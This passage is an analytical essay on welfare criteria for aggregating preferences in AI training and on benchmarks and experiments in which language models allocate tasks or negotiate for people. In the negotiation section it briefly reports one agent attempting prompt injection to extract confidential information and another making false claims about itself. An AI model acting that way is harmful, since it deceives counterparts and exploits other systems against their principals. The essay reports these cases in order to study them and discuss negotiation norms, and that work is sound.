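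All of these methods still need data. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the error depends on the number of people sampled from each group. Reaching the same number of people in a group takes a random sample ten times as large if the group makes up 1% of users rather than 10%. Developers can instead recruit more people from small groups, which seems the most direct remedy because no weighting rule can recover preferences that nobody recorded. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies how to choose whose preferences to collect.

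Groups may also mislead the developer on purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that people who understand how a method combines their choices can influence the result through the labels they give. Under maximin, a group gains by appearing badly served, as with Boris's false reports about his jobs.

The scores of different groups may not be comparable, as with other learned rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model fits that group's choices equally well. But this change could mean that the group no longer counts as the worst-off, and training would then prioritize another group. People who choose more consistently also get larger gaps between their scores, even if they don't care more.

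A developer can normalise the scores, for instance by setting each group's score for the starting model to 0 and its best achievable score to 1, but the earlier objections to normalising still apply. Gölz and colleagues assume a shared scale by giving everyone the same β in their theorems.

**Harmful preferences.** Suppose 2% of users want the model to insult an ethnic group and get no benefit from any polite answer. Under maximin they are the worst-off group, so training moves the model towards insults until another group is as badly off. The utilitarian criterion also counts these preferences, but at 2% of the total they would rarely decide the outcome.

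The usual reply is to exclude some answers before applying any criterion. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should align AI with people's aspirations, proposes a minimum standard that no preference can override, and acknowledges that this rules out many preferences people actually have. That is right for clear cases like this one, but excluding the insults isn't enough for maximin. The users who want them now get zero from every permitted answer, so maximin ranks all those answers equally and protects nobody. Leximin avoids this by comparing the answers by the utility of the next-worst-off group. The developer could also leave the harmful preference out of the utilities, but that requires a clear test of harm that doesn't exclude preferences that are merely unpopular.

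### Separate answers for separate users

The conflict in the 90 to 10 example disappears if the model's input shows which group the user belongs to. The model can then give long answers to the 90 users and short ones to the other ten, so everyone gets 10 units. Every criterion ranks this above the layered answer.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a related case for keeping preferences out of training. A model trained for one set of goals concentrates on answers that suit those goals, while a system that keeps a wider range of answers can choose among them for each user later. Training a separate model for each person would cost too much, and most people provide little feedback. Halpern and colleagues describe cheaper methods that learn a few shared reward components and estimate each user's mix of them from a handful of that user's choices.

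For matters of taste, such as length or tone, personalisation is a better solution than maximin. It has drawbacks for other kinds of disagreement. Halpern and colleagues mention the risk that it narrows the information people see and reinforces what they already believe. It also doesn't protect third parties. If a user wants persuasive lies about a neighbour, a model that suits the user makes the neighbour worse off. Users whose preferences the model hasn't yet learned still get a default answer, so the developer has to decide which groups it should suit.

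Finally, some outputs must be the same for everyone, such as a consensus statement, a public notice or the schedule for a shared cluster. Each user can have a personal model to argue for their preferred version, but the group still needs a rule for choosing one.

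## Tests of language models as allocators and as representatives

A language model can end up choosing outcomes for a group without being given a welfare criterion. Someone may ask it to divide work among several recipients, or to bargain for one person against other people's agents. Researchers have tested models in both roles.

### Models as allocators

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 recipients, smaller language models of very different ability. The tasks were factual questions and mathematics problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one nothing, and every answer had a cost proportional to its length. If a recipient failed, the allocator could pass the task to another, up to a limit.

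The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 tasks each, and grouped the tasks so that the same recipients tended to do well throughout a sequence. An allocator could therefore get more for its costs by relying on a few strong recipients, but the others then got little work. It knew each recipient by an anonymous label and a rating of general ability, and it could see how its three latest choices had turned out. The score was

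(1 − Gini) × return

Return is total points divided by total cost. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the allocator spread the tasks, and is 0 when everyone got the same number. If k of the 12 recipients share the tasks equally and the rest get none, 1 − Gini is k/12, so a Gini of 0.5 is as unequal as leaving out half the group.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
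| Rule: fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

(The scores differ slightly from the product of the other two columns, probably because they are averages over the 63 sequences.)

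DeepSeek-V3-0324 did best among the 20 models and GPT-5-High did worst. Only five beat random choice, and none beat either of the two simple rules at the top of the table. The better rule gives each task to the recipient who has had the fewest, and breaks ties in favour of the one with the highest return.

The figures reported by Shi and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation. An allocator aiming only to maximize output should have come close to the return of 122 that a simple rule achieved, but the models' returns ranged from 35 to 69. Their allocations were unequal without producing the output that might have justified the inequality. Grok 4, for example, got about the same return as random choice and spread the tasks less evenly.

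The paper's analysis of the recipients' ratings suggests a better explanation. The models that lead general chat rankings kept favouring recipients with high initial ratings, while DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-TurboS gave more weight to actual results. Relying on initial ratings over results is an error in judging who can do the work, so it doesn't show how a model weighs the recipients' welfare.

Return also differs from the utilitarian total. A recipient that solves nine tasks in ten with 300-token answers has half the return of one that solves six in ten with 100-token answers. Maximising return means choosing the second recipient, although it fails four times as often.

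### Whether tasks measure welfare

The benchmark treats each task as a benefit to whoever receives it, by analogy with work opportunities for people, but the recipients were programs that gained nothing from the work. People may welcome another task if they are paid for each one, but not if they already have too many. If the tasks were chores, the recipient with the most would be the worst off, and maximin would give the next one to another recipient. The benchmark accounts for the people who need the answers only in that correct answers raise the return.

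Because the benchmark multiplies productivity by equality in a different quantity, tasks received, its score doesn't rank outcomes by the recipients' utilities. Multiplying 1 − Gini by the recipients' average utility instead would give one of the standard welfare criteria, a generalised Gini. For two recipients with utilities of 1 and 3, the average is 2 and the Gini coefficient is 0.25, so the product is 1.5. This equals the weighted sum 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3.

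The score also cannot show how a model does by maximin. Dividing tasks among three recipients as (1, 4, 4) or as (2, 2, 5) gives the same total and the same Gini coefficient, but the smallest share is 1 task in the first division and 2 in the second.

It is also hard to say whether people would have done better, because Shi and colleagues compared the models with fixed rules, not with human allocators. The participants in the earlier experiments often protected the worst-off, but they were dividing money or harvests that somebody would keep. Someone assigning mathematics problems to 12 programs might reasonably care only about getting the problems solved.

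### How prompts change the allocation

When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning per choice, the equality of its allocations (1 − Gini) fell from 0.59 to 0.45 and its return rose. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-High changed in the same direction.

Shi and colleagues also added messages about equality to the instructions of ten models, the five best and the five worst. The average changes were:

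| Message | 1 − Gini | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of a reward for equality | +0.08 | −7.28 | +1.38 |
| Threat of a penalty for inequality | +0.08 | −6.26 | +1.52 |
| Evidence and appeals to accepted standards | +0.03 | −2.69 | +0.63 |
| Fairness presented as valuable in itself | +0.02 | −1.03 | +0.48 |

Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly. Under a threat, its 1 − Gini rose by 0.23 and its return fell by 18. The paper's text and tables give different starting values for some models, such as Hunyuan-TurboS, so the smaller changes are weak evidence.

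The paper describes these results as susceptibility to social influence. A simpler reading is that a threat of punishment for inequality gives a model information about what its operator wants. Either way, the default allocation poorly predicts what a model will do after someone rewrites its instructions. The best score with any of the messages was 34.8, for DeepSeek-V3-0324 with a promised reward, below the simple rule's 36.46.

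A designer can avoid this problem by having the model estimate how well each recipient would do a task and an ordinary program apply the welfare criterion to the estimates. A change in wording may still affect the estimates, but it won't change the criterion.

Developers have since released newer versions of many of these models, so the ranking describes 2025 systems. The problems with the score would remain whichever models were tested. Most of the researchers work at Tencent, whose Hunyuan-TurboS ranked fourth.

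### Games in which the criteria mostly agree

In the allocation benchmark, one model decides for everybody, whereas *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers cases in which two parties choose separately and each one's result depends on both choices. GPT-5.1 generated the 1,535 scenarios from a public catalogue of AI risks. Each scenario is a symmetric game with two players, two actions and numerical payoffs.

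In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Both states do better if both limit the weapons than if neither does, but each does best if it alone speeds up deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

The main measure was how often a model took the action with the highest total payoff. The average across 15 models was 61%, and scores ranged from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5. The models differed most in the prisoner's dilemma, where Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast only 2%.

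Cobben and colleagues also identified the best outcomes under maximin and Nash welfare, using each player's lowest payoff as the disagreement point. The same outcomes were best under all three criteria in 90% of the scenarios, including every scenario outside the game of Chicken.

The symmetry of the games explains most of this agreement. If the outcome with the highest total gives both players the same payoff, each gets half the total, and no other outcome can have a higher minimum, because the lower of two numbers is never more than half their sum. That outcome also maximizes Nash welfare, since the product of two gains with a given total is largest when they are equal. In some of the other games, the best outcomes are mirror images, such as (3, 2) and (2, 3), which every criterion ranks equally.

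In Chicken, each player does best by pressing on while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The criteria can then disagree, as with these illustrative payoffs:

| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Lowest payoff | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both give way | 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | 169 |
| Only one gives way | 5, 1 | 6 | 1 | 165 |
| Neither gives way | −10, −10 | −20 | −10 | 0 |

The sum ties the top two outcomes, while maximin and Nash welfare select the one in which both players give way. Ties like this were common in the benchmark. Since all the disagreement comes from Chicken, the criteria must differ in about 40% of its 379 scenarios. If the payoff for pressing on alone rose from 5 to 6, the sum and Nash welfare would both favour an outcome in which only one player gives way, and only maximin would still select (3, 3).

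Cobben and colleagues chose symmetrical games so that differences in power or information wouldn't obscure the problem of cooperation. Symmetry also makes the criteria agree more often than they would in asymmetrical cases. The criteria disagree about schedules P, Q and S because Amara's jobs take so much longer than Boris's and Carmen's, and no symmetrical game contains such a difference.

Counting every departure from the highest total as a failure is also problematic because the scenarios put the model in the position of one party, such as the minister. In a prisoner's dilemma, that party gets a better result by defecting whatever the other side does. A model that accelerates may therefore be a loyal representative, even though it would be a bad allocator for the two states together. Changing the rules of the game avoids the choice between loyalty and the joint result. The interventions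 that Cobben and colleagues tried improved outcomes by up to 31%, and mediation worked best, as it did for the learning agents in simulated games.

### Unequal agents in Project Deal

In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents represented 69 employees, each with a $100 budget from the company. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about their belongings, prices and bargaining style. The agents then traded the belongings in a chat channel without checking with anyone.

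Anthropic ran the market four times. In runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In runs B and C, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants rated the results of all four runs before they learned that run A was the real one. They then handed over the goods from that run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

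Shahidi and colleagues had argued that what people get from an agent depends partly on how capable it is. In runs B and C, people received models at random, so Anthropic could measure this effect. The p-value in the next table is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model made no difference.

| Comparison | Difference with Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
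|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that an offered item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Selling price, 44 items sold by both models | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Selling price, estimated from all deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buying price, estimated from all deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These differences are large for a market where the median price was $12 and the mean about $20. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. If the estimates from all deals are right, the same item would sell for $5.13 more, about a quarter of the mean price, with an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer than with a Haiku seller and an Opus buyer.

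Anthropic also reports that items cost $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of having a Haiku buyer, so differences between the items probably explain part of it. Even the smaller estimates could be somewhat too high, because they use only completed deals and, as Anthropic notes, Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better.

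Instructions to bargain hard made no reliable difference. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more for each item sold, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking price, the advantage was around $1, which could easily be chance (p = 0.275).

The price gaps matter more under some welfare criteria than others. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $20. At a price of $15, each gains $5. At $18, the seller gains $8 and the buyer gains $2. If a dollar counts the same for both, the utilitarian sum is $10 at either price, but the Nash product falls from 25 to 16 and the lowest gain falls from $5 to $2. A bad price for a weak agent therefore doesn't lower the utilitarian sum, because someone else in the market gains the money that the weak agent loses.

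Total welfare would fall if weak agents also prevented worthwhile deals, but the published totals show no sign of that. The four runs produced 782 deals, with 186 in run A and an average of about 199 in the other three. Opus users' two extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users instead of adding to the total. Two deals is a large difference per person, since participants in run A made about 5.4 each.

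### Whether people noticed

Participants rated each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users rated their satisfaction about 0.2 points higher on another seven-point scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

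The rankings are less clear. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, which is compatible with no preference (p = 0.345). But with only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model's results for the difference to be significant on the usual test. If 61% of people in general preferred the Opus results, as in this sample, a test of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six.

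An average near 4 on the fairness scale may also hide unfair deals. If 1 means unfair to the seller and 7 means unfair to the buyer, the ratings for a bad sale and a bad purchase by the same agent cancel out, so the average could have stayed at 4 even if every participant had noticed the pattern.

Still, people probably wouldn't notice, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic knew because it ran the same market several times, which an ordinary user can't do.

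### Tastes and instructions in Project Swap

In a more controlled sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each participant talked to Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and an agent then traded for them with other participants' agents. Participants also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic compare the tastes the agents inferred with the participants' own rankings.

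On average, an agent put two books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time. Ten books form 45 pairs, so that is about 27 pairs right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it is a weak basis for trading. Suppose two agents swap books because each expects its own principal to prefer the other book. If each is right 61% of the time and their errors are independent, both people gain in 37% of such swaps, one gains and one loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. (Agents would do better than this when they consider one book far superior.)

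According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their principals, and less because of how they traded. The earlier marketplace had a similar problem when one employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste well, but he had no use for a second one. As with Amara's two simulations, knowing more about the person would have improved the result under any welfare criterion.

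Anthropic then repeated each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model affected its results more than its instructions did, as in *Project Deal*. NDTV Profit reports that agents told to be ruthless did slightly better than the others. More cooperative agents sometimes took a book their principal liked less so that everyone would get one.

That is close to what a maximin designer would want, because going without a book is probably the worst result. But a cooperative agent gives up something that belongs to its principal, and it may misjudge how much its principal loses and how much the other person gains. Such an instruction is easiest to defend if everyone has agreed to it beforehand.

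Anthropic ran both experiments on its own models, with its own employees as principals, and it has an interest in how the models it sells compare. It describes *Project Deal* as a pilot with self-selected participants. They were colleagues trading personal belongings, with money from their employer, in a market that Anthropic had not made especially competitive. Strangers or companies might bargain harder, which could widen or narrow the gap between strong and weak agents. The random assignment makes it credible that the stronger model got better prices in this group, but the dollar amounts may not apply elsewhere.

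### Norms for agents that negotiate

In October 2026, NDTV Profit, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers serve their clients while respecting fair outcomes. The company was reportedly considering "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. Other questions were how often an agent should ask its user for guidance, and how it can judge whether another AI system is reliable without becoming ever more suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment.

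Such norms could restrict how agents behave or what outcomes they accept. A ban on deception restricts behaviour, and the case for it doesn't depend on any welfare criterion. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as jobs and rental contracts. NDTV Profit reports that in one of them an agent tried to obtain confidential information by prompt injection, which means inserting instructions to another system into the text it reads. Agents also say false things without planning to cheat. In *Project Deal*, an agent arranging a day out with a colleague's dog claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a human online.

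Rules against deception do not remove a stronger model's advantage. An agent can get a better price by asking for more at the start or waiting longer, as honest human negotiators do. Opus first asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same stone and accepted $35.

A norm about outcomes could reduce that advantage, for instance by requiring agents to divide the gains from a deal equally, which would mean a price of $15 for the lamp. The agents would then be applying a welfare criterion, and the stronger agent's principal would do worse as a result. The comparison with lawyers gives such a norm only limited support, because a lawyer may not lie to the other side but is not normally expected to get them a good price.

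Norms of this kind also need a way to check that both sides follow them. If ruthless agents do slightly better, each owner has a reason to use one while others follow the norm. Anthropic is considering giving agents digitally signed documents that confirm their users' instructions and goals and the rules the agents must follow. An agent could then refuse to make concessions to a counterpart without the right document. But a signature can't prove that either side is honest about its limits. A buyer who understates the most he would pay gets a lower price, just as Boris got more machine time by exaggerating what he could finish elsewhere.

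### Reducing the effects of unequal representation

The most direct remedy is to give everyone equally good agents. An employer or marketplace that supplies the agents can do this, as Anthropic did in runs A and D. Giving everyone the weaker model would also be equal but could leave people worse off than necessary, so a maximin designer would choose the best model the operator can afford for everyone. This remedy fails when people bring their own agents. Vaccaro points out that AI negotiators could help people who can't afford a professional, but could also widen inequality if the best ones remain available mainly to the wealthy.

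An operator can instead make the result depend less on bargaining skill. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that markets of AI agents may increase inequality, and consider auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly. One suitable type is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two people would pay at most $70 and $60 for a bike, the first gets it for $60. Each buyer does best by bidding their true maximum, because their bid decides only whether they win, not what they pay. A weak agent given its principal's maximum therefore does as well as a strong one.

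An auction needs at least two interested buyers, which many second-hand goods don't attract. It also favours people with more money, unless everyone has a similar budget, as the participants in *Project Deal* did. It can't help a principal whose agent has misjudged what they want. To understand the principal better, the agent needs a longer interview or permission to ask questions during the negotiation. The results of *Project Swap* suggest that this may help more than better haggling.

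Since people may not notice a bad result, the operator also has to look for it. It could rerun a sample of negotiations with the models swapped, as Anthropic did, and publish the difference in prices. It should report the results of the worst-off principals as well as the average, because an average fairness rating of 4 would not have shown any problem in *Project Deal*.

Someone must have the power to act on what the operator finds. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects that a few platforms will control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would rather divide powers among several institutions, and asks whether a person harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach anyone able to correct it. Within one marketplace, the operator could cancel a deal or refund part of the price. If the buyer's agent and the seller's agent belong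 to different platforms, the two companies would have to agree in advance on who hears the complaint and which records each must keep.
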